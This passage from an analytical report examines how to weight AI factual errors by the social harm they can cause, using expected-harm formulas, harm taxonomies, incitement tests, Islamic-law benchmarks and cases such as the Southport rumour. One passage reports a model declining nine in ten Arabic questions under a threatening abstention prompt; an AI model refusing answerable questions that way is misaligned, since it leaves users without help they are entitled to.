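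Their example compares a post claiming that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant with a politician's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Neither contains a call to action, and both could spread widely. The vaccine post may score higher on believability and the accusation on social fragmentation. Two organisations could give identical answers to the questionnaire but check the posts in a different order if they weight those two factors differently.

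The printed worksheet is hard to reconcile with this refusal, because it has a box for each dimension's subtotal and then a box marked "total". One of the four experts who reviewed a draft cautioned against adding the dimensions up. Believability has twelve questions and social fragmentation has six, so believability can count for twice as much in a plain sum, although nobody decided that it should. The worksheet also suggests subtracting the number of "don't know" answers from the number of "yes" answers. This would make a claim about an event that happened an hour ago look less urgent, because the fact-checker would still have many unknowns.

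Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that four reviewers are too few to validate the framework. They also did not test whether messages with higher scores later cause more harm.

### Expected harm as a formula

Neither Cunliffe-Jones nor Sehat and colleagues give a formula, but the steps they describe can fit into one. The following is a reconstruction. For a false claim *c*,

$$H(c) = \sum_h P(B)\times P(A_h \mid B)\times M_h$$

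Here $P(B)$ is the probability that the people who receive the claim believe it. $P(A_h \mid B)$ is the probability that, if they do, enough of them act on it to bring about harm *h*. $M_h$ is the magnitude of that harm, and the sum runs over all the harms the claim might cause. The result is the expected harm, which an evaluator could use as the weight $w_i$ of an error. The formula does not include whether the claim creates a false picture of events, because that is part of deciding whether there is an error to weight.

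Suppose the false sentence about the temple could lead to two harms, an arson attack on the accused community's meeting hall, with a magnitude of 100, and a boycott of its shops, with a magnitude of 10. If the resident posts the answer, there might be an even chance that the neighbourhood group believes it, and given belief, a 2% chance of arson and a 30% chance of a boycott. The expected harm is then

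$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 2.5$$

The student, who knows nothing about the town, is more likely to believe the sentence, say with a probability of 0.8. But if the chance of either harm following is only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.0088, about 1/280 of the expected harm for the other reader. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the difference comes from how likely each reader is to act on the sentence, not how likely each is to believe it. A measure of how convincing a false answer is would wrongly rank the student's case as the more harmful one.

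Several FABLE dimensions correspond to parts of the formula. Believability affects $P(B)$, actionability affects $P(A_h \mid B)$, and likelihood of spread affects the number of people who could believe and act. Exploitativeness affects more than one part, since frightened people may be both easier to convince and easier to hurt. Social fragmentation is hard to fit into the formula, which treats each claim separately. If a hundred false stories about a community each make its neighbours slightly more hostile, the hundredth may lead to violence that it couldn't have caused by itself. Under both models, fact-checkers should consider repetition, but neither model includes a way to divide the blame for the violence among the hundred stories.

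The formula also overstates harm when people would have acted anyway. If someone was going to attack the meeting hall regardless, the false sentence did not cause the attack. A stricter version would replace $P(A_h \mid B)$ with the difference that belief makes, $P(A_h \mid B) - P(A_h \mid \text{not } B)$. That fits the idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it requires estimating what believers would have done without the belief, which nobody observes.

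Sehat and colleagues would reject adding up the harms, because it requires a common unit for arson, lost trade and damaged elections. They leave judgments like the example's choice of 100 for arson and 10 for a boycott to organisations. An evaluator who shares their view can still use the formula within each kind of harm and report a separate total for each.

### One attacker or a thousand voters

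The number of people who must act changes how expected harm grows as a claim spreads. Suppose that each person who believes a story like Pizzagate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the place it names, independently of the others. With *N* believers, the probability of at least one attack is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

Suppose another false claim leads 5% of its believers to switch their vote in an election that one candidate would otherwise win by 2,000 votes. Each switch from the leading candidate to the other narrows the gap by two votes, so 1,001 switches change the winner.

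| Believers | Chance of at least one attack | Chance that the election result changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 19,000 | 85% | 5% |
| 21,000 | 88% | 94% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Someone who believes the election claim is 500 times as likely to act on it as someone who believes the claim that could prompt an attack. But if each claim has 10,000 believers, an attack is more likely than not, while the election is safe because only about 500 people will have switched their votes. The risk of an attack starts with the first believer and rises steadily, whereas the risk to the election stays near zero and then jumps within a narrow range of believer numbers.

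A single false answer from a chatbot can matter if one person believing it is enough to cause harm. A single false answer about a candidate will not decide an election, but a chatbot may give the same answer to everyone who asks, and it can then mislead thousands of people without anyone sharing a post.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, especially for rare acts. If each believer's chance of attacking is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one attack among 10,000 believers drops from 63% to 10%. Those two rates would be very hard to tell apart by asking believers what they intend to do. People also don't act independently. They encourage each other, and a crowd may do something that none of its members would have done alone. An average rate also hides that most believers would never attack anyone while a few are dangerous.

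### Harm taxonomies for AI

The formula needs a list of possible harms, and AI researchers have compiled several. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types:

- representational harms, which reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups
- allocative harms, which deprive people of opportunities or money
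- quality-of-service harms, which arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others
- interpersonal harms, which damage relations between people, and which include violence, loss of privacy and poorer health
- societal harms, which affect whole systems such as public knowledge, culture and politics

Shelby and colleagues divide these into twenty subtypes. The false sentence about the temple could belong to at least three: it demeans a social group, misinforms the public, and spreads a false idea about a culture. They expect such overlaps and say the order of their list is not a ranking. The list can keep an evaluator from overlooking a kind of harm, but adding up a claim's categories would count some of the same damage twice.

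If a chatbot makes more mistakes for people who write in a minority language, they get worse service even if each mistake is trivial. This quality-of-service harm comes from the difference in error rates between groups, so an evaluator has to compare groups of users to find it rather than weight each error by itself.

*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) groups the harms of language models by the stage at which they arise. Its five categories are harms before deployment, harms from the model's direct output, deliberate misuse, effects on society, and harms in downstream uses such as medicine and education. Factual errors fall under direct output, as a problem of quality and reliability. But that category also lists misinformation and demographic stereotypes separately, and the temple sentence fits all three. A team that files it as a reliability problem may send it to engineers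 who count errors, and the people who study bias may never see it.

Chen and colleagues also contrast severity with prevalence. Fatal medical advice may be very rare, while minor errors are constant and can add up to a large effect over millions of users. They suggest zero tolerance for severe failures in critical uses and monitoring for common, moderate ones. They do not estimate how often any of the harms occurs because they consider that beyond the scope of a qualitative review. The review covers 200 studies, but some of its citations do not match the text. For instance, a finding credited to "Okafor's WebText 3 study" cites a paper by other people on a different subject. The categories are usable without the figures, but anyone who wants the figures is better off looking them up in the original studies.

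Neither taxonomy explains how to adjust for the setting. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that this is a general fault. They write that most people in the field agree that context matters, but not on how to account for it. Their answer is "vernacularization", a term from the anthropology of human rights for a community's reworking of a general principle to fit its own norms. It differs from translation because the community does the reworking, instead of experts who hand down a finished list.

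Kennedy and Vargas Campos use schools as their example. A general taxonomy might define misinformation harm as the spread of false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. They argue that in a school, the same information also weakens the relationship between pupils and teachers, undermines trust in teaching and deprives pupils of a chance to develop. Teachers may get the blame for a machine's mistake. They conclude that misinformation is much more harmful in education than elsewhere, and possibly catastrophic.

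Kennedy and Vargas Campos argue convincingly that a setting can add harms that a general list leaves out. They are less convincing on how much worse those harms are, because they offer no measurements. They also based their example on education research, although they say a community should do this work. Their method would be harder to apply to the town. A school has some shared purposes, but the two religious communities might disagree about which false stories are dangerous, and somebody would have to decide whose list to use.

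### Whether a demeaning falsehood is a harm in itself

Cunliffe-Jones and the researchers who study representational harm disagree about where harm begins. For Cunliffe-Jones, a false belief leads to harm only if it contributes to a verifiable injury, so a false sentence that leaves a reader with a low opinion of a religious community has not yet harmed anyone. Researchers on representational harm count a demeaning depiction as a harm in itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes stereotypes, cultural misrepresentation and erasure among such harms, without requiring that anyone act on them.

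These researchers also disagree about what the harm consists of. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) use a theory of language that separates the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects on the world. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request and the effect may be that the salt arrives. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that a system's output performs. The harm is the effect of those acts, which they define as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more status, power or opportunity than others.

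Corvi and colleagues argue that entrenchment happens as soon as the system generates the output, because the output reproduces the hierarchy. Changes in what people believe or feel may come at the same time or later. They contrast this view with that of Chien and Danks, who define representational harm by its effects on people's minds, such as stress or a changed sense of identity. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) relies least on effects on readers. It measures representational harm in a language model for medical text from the probabilities the model assigns to words when a sentence describes, say, a Black woman instead of a white man, so it can find harm even if no patient or doctor reads any output.

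In practice, the two views agree on many demeaning claims, because Cunliffe-Jones counts falsehoods that damage a vulnerable person's mental health and those that contribute to harm through years of repetition. The views differ on a claim that demeans a group but leads to no injury that anyone could verify. Cunliffe-Jones excludes such claims mainly because fact-checkers should spend their time on claims with consequences, and because a strict definition helps to resist excessive regulation of false speech that harms nobody. The opposing argument is that a group's standing in society is one of its interests, so a falsehood that lowers that standing does damage even if nobody can trace a particular lost job or broken window to it.

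That reply is persuasive about standing, which people plainly care about and can lose, but less so about single sentences. Corvi and colleagues classify outputs by the acts they perform, but they do not test whether one such output entrenches anything. If entrenchment follows from the definition, no test could disprove it. Cunliffe-Jones's account can at least be compared with outcomes, although nobody has done this yet.

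The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. A news summary that gives the wrong religion for the suspect in a violent attack does not demean that religion, call its members dangerous or describe them as all alike, so it fits none of the patterns in Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy very well. In a tense town, the error could still lead to an attack on the religion's members, a risk an evaluator would catch by asking Cunliffe-Jones's questions. A false and insulting remark about the same religion, made to one reader far away, would score high for representational harm and close to zero in Cunliffe-Jones's model. An evaluator who used only one account would miss one of these errors.

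For Corvi and colleagues, a true statement can still be demeaning or stereotyping, and flattering stereotypes count along with hostile ones. A score for factual errors can include only false statements, so a chatbot that demeaned a group with carefully selected true statements would need a separate test.

In the formula, representational harm would be an extra term that does not depend on belief or action:

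$$H(c) = D(c) + \sum_h P(B)\times P(A_h \mid B)\times M_h$$

Here $D(c)$ is the harm that the depiction does by itself. In Cunliffe-Jones's model it is zero. If it is greater than zero, the insulting remark keeps some weight even when its only reader is harmless. An evaluator can estimate $D(c)$ without knowing who will read the answer, but needs to know something about the society, since a hierarchy that disadvantages a group in one country may not exist in another. Such hierarchies usually change slowly, whereas the probability that somebody acts on a false claim can change overnight, for example if a fight breaks out at the temple site.

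## What religious, ethnic and political context changes

An evaluator has to know which facts about a setting make a false claim more dangerous to judge how much a fight at the temple site matters. Lawyers and researchers who study mass violence have listed such facts. They made their lists with speeches, broadcasts and leaflets in mind, so the lists need some changes before anyone can apply them to a chatbot's mistakes.

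### Two tests for human speakers

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2011 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops on how countries apply this rule. The experts found that many countries had no such law, and that others had vague ones and used them against minorities. In October 2012 they met in Rabat, Morocco, and adopted a plan of action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). Under the Rabat plan, a court that has to decide whether a statement is criminal incitement considers six things:

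- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough
- content and form, including how provocative and direct the statement is
- extent, which covers the size of the audience, how often it heard the statement and whether it had the means to act
- likelihood, meaning a reasonable probability that the statement would lead fairly directly to action against the group

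The experts set a high threshold because they wanted limits on speech to remain exceptional. According to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, a statement has to meet all six parts to count as a crime.

The other list comes from efforts to prevent violence. In the early 2000s Susan Benesch noticed that political leaders in many countries had used strikingly similar rhetoric in the months and years before major violence. The Dangerous Speech Project defines dangerous speech as anything said, written or pictured that makes its audience more likely to attack people from another group or to approve of such attacks. Its practical guide, which revises an earlier text by Benesch, has analysts look at the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous even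 though its speaker is unknown.

Neither list is a tested method of prediction. The Dangerous Speech Project calls its verdicts educated guesses, because people commit violence for many reasons, which they often don't fully understand themselves.

### Seven variables a rater could record

Between them, the two lists suggest seven facts that a rater could write down about a false claim and its setting.

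| Variable | What to record | Why it can change the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is described | The person or group, and what they stand for locally | People may blame a whole group for what one member supposedly did |
| Who reads it | Readers' fears, and their means to act | A frightened audience is easier to move to violence |
| Power | Laws and customs that disadvantage the group | Attackers may expect no punishment |
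| Past violence | Earlier attacks and unsettled grievances | Each attack lowers the barrier to the next |
| Timing | Time since the last incident, and whether officials have released the facts | Rumours meet less resistance when there is no official account |
| Language | The language of the claim, and who can check the original | A claim in the reader's mother tongue may persuade more |
| Authority | How far readers trust the source, and what other sources they have | People act on what they trust |

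Some of this context is easy to look up, such as Pakistan's treatment of the Ahmadi, a religious minority. Pakistani law treats their beliefs as blasphemous, and in 2014 a teenager walked into a police station and shot dead an Ahmadi man in custody. The Dangerous Speech Project argues that hostile speech about the Ahmadi is more dangerous in Pakistan because the state has shown that it won't protect them.

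There is less evidence for other variables. The point about language rests on conversations in Kenya after the violence that followed the 2007 election. More than one Kenyan told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads and one in their mother tongue with their hearts. That is a plausible account of how persuasion works, but it includes no measurement that a rater could turn into a number.

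The variables also overlap. A riot last week is both past violence and a fact about timing, and it will have frightened readers too, so a rater who gave points for all three would count it three times. The yes-or-no questions in FABLE, the fact-checkers' questionnaire, have a similar problem.

OHCHR also says that the law should protect people from hostility, discrimination and violence, but should not protect religions or beliefs from criticism. For this reason, the Rabat experts asked states to repeal their blasphemy laws. The same principle suits a scoring scheme. A rater who followed it would give more weight to a false date for the founding of a religion only if the error put someone at risk, not just because believers found it disrespectful.

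### What changes when a machine makes the error

An evaluator who applies the Rabat test to language models has to drop the requirement of intent. The Rabat experts had good reason to include it, to avoid criminalising careless people. But a language model that gets a suspect's religion wrong has no intent to stir up hatred, so its error could never meet a test that requires all six parts, whatever harm followed. The evaluator is estimating harm, and a mob that believes a false story does the same harm whether or not anyone meant to deceive it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) notes that a false rumour of a planned attack by a rival group can make violence look like self-defence, even if the person who passed it on didn't intend that.

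Still, a speaker's intent is some evidence of risk. Someone who wants a riot will repeat a false claim, choose receptive listeners and wait for the right moment. A chatbot that makes the same claim by mistake does none of this, so its error is probably less dangerous, at least until an agitator finds and repeats it.

The Dangerous Speech Project uses the term "second speaker" for someone who passes on another person's message, often distorting it. In 2017 a video of a child being kidnapped spread through India on WhatsApp. A Pakistani charity had staged the kidnapping for an awareness campaign, and in the original the child comes home safely. The Indian version left out the ending and the charity's name, and accused people in India of kidnapping children. As this and similar rumours spread, mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018. The charity had neither stated nor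 intended anything false. A rater assessing a chatbot's error would have to record the authority of both the chatbot and whoever is likely to pass the claim on.

Raters also have to consider the impression that the whole message leaves on the reader, not only the false claim. The Dangerous Speech Project lists five hallmarks of dangerous messages: dehumanising a group, accusing it of planning an attack, depicting it as a threat to the purity of one's own group, claiming that it attacks women and girls, and questioning the loyalty of people who sympathise with it. Misstating a suspect's religion has none of these hallmarks by itself. But if the rest of a news summary truthfully reports that the suspect murdered several girls, the error turns the summary into a story about a minority attacking girls.

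The change of purpose calls for two smaller changes. The first is to use degrees rather than a criminal court's yes or no. The Dangerous Speech Project places messages on a spectrum from harmless to very dangerous but attaches no numbers. The second is to count more than physical violence, which is all the Project counts, mainly because violence is easier to measure and agree on. A machine's errors can get people arrested, dismissed or shunned, so a rater would do better with the wider range of the Rabat plan, which includes discrimination and hostility.

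### When context changes what is true

The setting sometimes determines whether a claim is an error at all, though the discussion so far has assumed that it changes only the harm. The four main Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, agree on much but differ on many details of worship. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a congregational funeral prayer when the body is somewhere else, and the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. If a user asks whether a congregation may hold this prayer, a chatbot that answers "no" is wrong only under the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools.

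*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish between schools of Islamic law. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from rulings in an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait, and Arabic speakers reviewed them. The rulings cover prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage. Each of the 120 questions has four answers and appears in two languages, making 960 items. Six models answered according to a named school, and GPT-4o graded each reply as fully correct, partly correct or wrong.

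| Model | English: fully correct | English: wrong | Arabic: fully correct | Arabic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| Allam | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 39% | 7% | 47% |

Every model did worse in Arabic, although the source is in Arabic and the English questions are translations. This includes Fanar and Allam, which are designed for both languages. The grading was also less reliable in Arabic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, and two humans reached only 0.69 in Arabic. Some answers graded partly correct may deserve higher marks, because a model could lose credit for adding relevant but unrequested information.

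GPT-4o got 56% of the English questions fully right for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Gemini had nearly as large a gap in their results, with 50% for Hanafi and 34% for Maliki, although they write that it doesn't show this disparity. The gap could also come from the answer key. The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several Hanafi entries. If the key has fewer mistakes for one school, a model will score higher on that school even if its answers are no better.

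Atif and colleagues then told the three best models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. One prompt warned the model that it would go to jail for a mistake, and a stricter one added that the user would be imprisoned and fined too. They tested these prompts on a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language. With the milder prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got about 1% wrong, or one answer at most. In English it declined only 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined nothing in English and got 45% wrong. With the stricter prompt, Fanar declined only 4% of the English questions, down from 25%.

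In Arabic, Gemini avoided nearly all errors but left nine in ten people without an answer. Atif and colleagues praise this caution, but the English results make it doubtful that its abstentions reflected the limits of its knowledge. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more accurate on general factual tests. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the problem the benchmark exposes does not depend on the models' age.

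In the weighted error rate, the choice of school of Islamic law affects the error term $e_i$ rather than the weight $w_i$. "The funeral prayer for an absent person is not prescribed" has $e_i = 0$ for a Maliki reader who asks about her own practice and $e_i = 1$ for a Shafi'i reader. The values differ because the sentence doesn't name a school, so its meaning depends on the reader's situation. If the chatbot adds "in the Maliki school", the claim is true for everybody. Full Fact's chatbots made a similar mistake when they presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

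The remedy is therefore simple and doesn't require estimating harm. A model can say which school its answer follows, list the differences between schools, or ask the user which school they want. FiqhQA cannot measure how often models do this unprompted, because its questions always specify a school, whereas real users may not think to mention one.

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) evaluated longer texts. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars and had GPT-4o, Fanar and the Islamic chatbot Ansari AI each write an essay on every title. OpenAI's o3 model, which had tools for looking up verses and other sources, marked the essays from 1 to 5. For Islamic accuracy, GPT-4o scored 3.93, Ansari AI 3.68 and Fanar 2.76. For citations, GPT-4o scored 3.38, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82.

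In a second procedure, a model compared the three essays on each topic side by side and rated Ansari AI best for Islamic accuracy on 42 of the 50 topics, although GPT-4o had the higher average mark in the first procedure. Mushtaq and colleagues regard the two procedures as supporting each other, but while both put Fanar last, they put different models first. One human reviewer looked over the model's judgments and changed none of them. For future work, Mushtaq and colleagues recommend panels of three to five scholars. They also leave separate testing across the schools of law to future work, so an essay that presented one school's view as that of all Muslims might have gone unnoticed.

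Mushtaq and colleagues write that even minor errors in this field can cause spiritual or physical harm, but neither they nor Atif and colleagues measured harm. FiqhQA gives a wrong ruling on divorce, which could upend a family, the same weight as a wrong ruling on an optional prayer, which might trouble nobody. Spiritual harm is also hard to fit into a definition that requires an injury others can verify. A believer who learns that a chatbot's advice led her to perform a ritual wrongly for years may consider this a serious loss, but an evaluator who doesn't share her faith would have to take her word for it. Counting her loss as harm would protect her interest in practising her religion correctly, which is different from protecting a doctrine against insult.

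### "Good morning" in the West Bank

In other cases the claim is false for every reader, and the setting changes only the consequences. On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His caption was "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation rendered this as "hurt them", or "attack them" in some accounts, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

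A police spokeswoman confirmed the Palestinian man's arrest to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. In colloquial Arabic, "good morning" is one letter away from the phrase police mistook it for, and no officer who could read Arabic saw the post before the arrest. The officers also knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, and the photo in the post seemed to fit. They discovered the mistake while questioning the man and soon released him.

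How much of the harm was due to the error? With $A$ for the harmful act and $B$ for belief in the false claim, the share of the risk that comes from the belief is

$$\frac{P(A \mid B) - P(A \mid \text{not } B)}{P(A \mid B)}$$

Here the share is close to 1, because police don't normally arrest people for wishing their friends a good morning, and they released the man when they learned that was what he had written. But the error did harm only because there had been earlier bulldozer attacks, the readers had the power to arrest, and nobody at hand could check the Arabic. A colleague abroad who saw the same translation under the same photo would probably have been puzzled and asked what it meant.

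The case also shows a gap in the dangerous speech framework. The victim had written a harmless sentence, the police were the only readers who mattered, and no violence occurred. A rater looking for a hostile message about a group would have found one in the translation and concluded that Israelis were the ones in danger.

Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, use this arrest to argue that researchers have neglected the worst translation errors. They call an error critical if the translation departs drastically from the original meaning and could mislead people, with possible consequences for health, safety, legal standing, reputation, religion or finances. One of their categories covers translations that introduce hatred or abuse missing from the original. Under this definition, changing a greeting to a threat would be critical wherever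 it appeared. That makes sense for a translation service, which usually can't know who will read the result, but it also means that a mistake gets the same label whether a puzzled colleague or the police see it.

### The false name in Southport

On 29 July 2024 a knife attacker killed three girls and injured several other people at a children's dance party in Southport, in north-west England. Police arrested a 17-year-old, and the law restricted publication of his name because of his age. A false name, "Ali al-Shakati", soon spread online. Full Fact (2024) also recorded online claims that he was Muslim or had recently arrived on a small boat. The police said that the name was wrong and that the suspect had been born in Cardiff.

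*From rumours to riots* (2024), by the extremism research group ISD, traces the false name to a post on X. A little-known website, Channel3 Now, put it in an article, which was cited by accounts with large followings, including one with 2.8 million followers. By 3pm the next day, the name had been mentioned more than 30,000 times on X alone. The four most widely shared posts containing it all mentioned the man's supposed religion. TikTok was still suggesting the name as a search about nine hours after the police had denied it. That evening, a crowd attacked the mosque near the scene and fought with police. Unrest then spread to other towns and cities. The police made more than 800 arrests in the first few weeks, according to HMICFRS's *Terms of reference for a rapid review* (2024), and Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots* reports that more than 300 officers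 were injured.

Almost every variable increased the danger. The victims were young girls, the false claim blamed a religious minority, a mosque was close by, officials had released very little information, and far-right networks could gather a crowd within a day. The setting would have been just as dangerous if the first false post had come from a chatbot.

People disagree on how much of the violence to attribute to the rumour. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, writes that the false identification "directly gave rise" to the riot on 30 July. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, writes in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that the causes were complex and that online content "further fuelled" the spread of the disorder. In the same review, as quoted in The Lead's *"No single issue" led to Southport riot, police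 review finds*, it says that no single factor explains why the disorder spread.

The claims differ partly because GNET is writing about the first night and the inspectorate about the whole wave of disorder. The rumour accounts well for the choice of target on the first night, since a crowd angry about a murder had no other obvious reason to attack a mosque. It explains the later riots less well. The police had denied the name by midday on 30 July, before the first riot started, yet the disorder went on for more than a week. Some of the later rioters must have not heard the correction, not believed it or not cared. The inspectorate is the better guide to the unrest as a whole. It conducted over 210 interviews and found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the disorder in advance, whereas ISD published its account two days after the stabbing.

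Under the formula, the belief's share of the risk depends heavily on how likely a riot would have been without the rumour, which no one can observe. Suppose the chance of a riot that night was 60% with the rumour. If it would have been 20% without the rumour, the rumour accounts for two-thirds of the risk. If it would have been 50%, the rumour accounts for only a sixth. Even a good estimate would cover all the falsehoods together, so it would not separate the effect of the wrong religion from that of the wrong name or the invented boat journey.

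*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. It uses the 2024 riots to illustrate that unrest usually has long-term causes and a short-term trigger. A false claim can be the trigger without being the reason so many people were ready to riot. One answer can set off a riot but can't produce years of resentment, so an evaluator who assigns weights to errors mostly needs to know about triggers.

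### Falsehoods made with AI

People invented the Southport story, although AI may have helped to spread it. GNET cites a report in *The Guardian* that Channel3 Now may use AI to write its news. The website probably repeated the falsehood instead of inventing it. GNET names the site as the origin of the speculation, but ISD found an earlier post on X with the same details. If a language model wrote the article, it made the same kind of error as a chatbot that treats an unreliable post as a source.

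*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* covers a later case that involves AI more directly. Researchers applied a harm risk model to a collection of false content made with AI and identified two items about the behaviour of Muslims and the "patriots" who combat them as potential triggers or justifications for unrest or violence. Two years earlier, rioters in the UK had attacked a mosque over a false story about a Muslim. The finding is about what the items could do, so no outcome can be attributed to them. Both were disinformation, meaning that somebody used AI to deceive people deliberately.

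A chatbot could make the same claims by mistake, but that seems less common, judging by how well chatbots did on the more sensitive topics in Full Fact's daily tests. The 2017 arrest is the only case here in which an accidental machine error clearly led to harm, and that error came from a translation system.

### Moving the Southport claim

On 13 April 2024, three months before Southport, a man stabbed people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025) reports that accounts on X and Telegram claimed police sources had confirmed the attacker was Jewish. Others spread the name and photo of a man who had nothing to do with the attack. His name was mentioned 72,000 times, although many of those mentions were attempts to correct the story. Several far-right accounts that shared his name had earlier said the attacker was Muslim.

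As in Southport, people misidentified the Sydney knife attacker's religion within hours. But in Sydney they also falsely accused a real person, who had to live with strangers believing he was a murderer. Politicians threatened social media companies with legal consequences, and both sides of politics supported new laws on misinformation. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which part of the setting mattered most. The religion, the country and the state of community relations were all different, and the Sydney attacker was a dead adult whom police were free to name.

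Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Southport on the evening of 29 July 2024 that the suspect is a Muslim who came by boat. If it told a user there the same thing in July 2026, the claim would be just as false, but the user could look up the real attacker in seconds, and there would be no crowd for an angry reader to join. The risk of an immediate attack would therefore be almost zero. The claim could still do some harm by adding to the long-term resentment that makes the next trigger more dangerous.

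If the date stays the same but the suspect's falsely reported religion is changed to Anglican, the report is just as inaccurate about him but poses almost no danger to others. Few people in England would hold Anglicans responsible for a murder by one of them, so a crowd would be unlikely to march on the parish church.

During a crisis, a distant reader who reposts an answer can be as dangerous as a local one, so a rater needs to record where the claim is likely to spread as well as where the reader is. A user who asks the question from Sydney on the same evening could repost the answer to people near Southport. ISD's investigation linked an earlier version of Channel3 Now's website to an address in Pakistan, and other reporting placed the people behind it in Pakistan, the United States or both, yet they helped spread the false name to people near Southport. The student who reads about the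 temple from another continent is also distant, but seemed to have almost no chance of causing harm. On an ordinary day, few people in the town would be looking for news about the temple, and the student's repost would probably reach nobody with a reason to act on it.

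## Turning severity into a weighted score

An evaluator who has recorded how bad each error is, and in what setting it occurred, still needs a single figure to compare two models. The usual method gives every error a number of points, adds up the points and divides by the number of answers:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w(s_i, c_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, the sum runs over the errors in them, $s_i$ is the severity of error $i$, and $c_i$ is its social context. The rule $w$ turns severity and context into a weight. Lower scores are better. If every weight is 1 and no answer contains more than one error, $S$ is the ordinary error rate.

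To compute $S$, an evaluator needs to weight only the errors. The weighted error rate $E$ also requires deciding how bad a wrong answer would have been on each question the model got right. But $S$ is not a proportion, so readers can't interpret a score of 0.2 points per answer unless they know the weights.

### Points for translation errors

The best-established system of this kind is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which is used in translation and by default weights errors by severity alone. It came out of two European Union projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. A professional translator compares a translation with the original, highlights each error, and labels it with a type, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a page of an online MQM tutorial, gives the default multipliers as 0 for neutral remarks, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major errors and 25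 for the highest class, which most other sources call critical. Each error type can also have its own weight, so a client who cares about terminology can double the points for wrong terms. The evaluator adds up the points, divides the total by the number of words and subtracts the result from 1. A 1,000-word text with one critical error scores 0.975 and passes if that is above a threshold chosen in advance.

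According to the tutorial, an error that is critical in one project may be minor or neutral in another, so there cannot be a universal metric. A project manager has to design the metric to fit what the client and the translation company agreed on. The metric therefore accounts for context only once, for the whole job. This works for translation because everyone involved knows what the text is for, but a company that runs a chatbot doesn't know whether the next question about the town's architecture will come from the student abroad or the resident.

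Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem in *Experts, Errors, and Context* because they wanted one metric for machine translation in general. Professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, including some translations by humans. The researchers removed the class of critical errors, which they describe as "disproportionately harmful for a particular application", because its definition often depends on the context and they expected the boundary between major and critical errors to be highly subjective. That was reasonable for a test with no particular reader in mind, but a weight for social context is meant to capture critical errors.

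To choose the weight of a major error, Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. They resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was, and chose 5 as the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. This criterion is statistical and provides no evidence that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one. They also set minor punctuation errors at 0.1 and passages too garbled to mark up at 25. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", still has a weight of 5.

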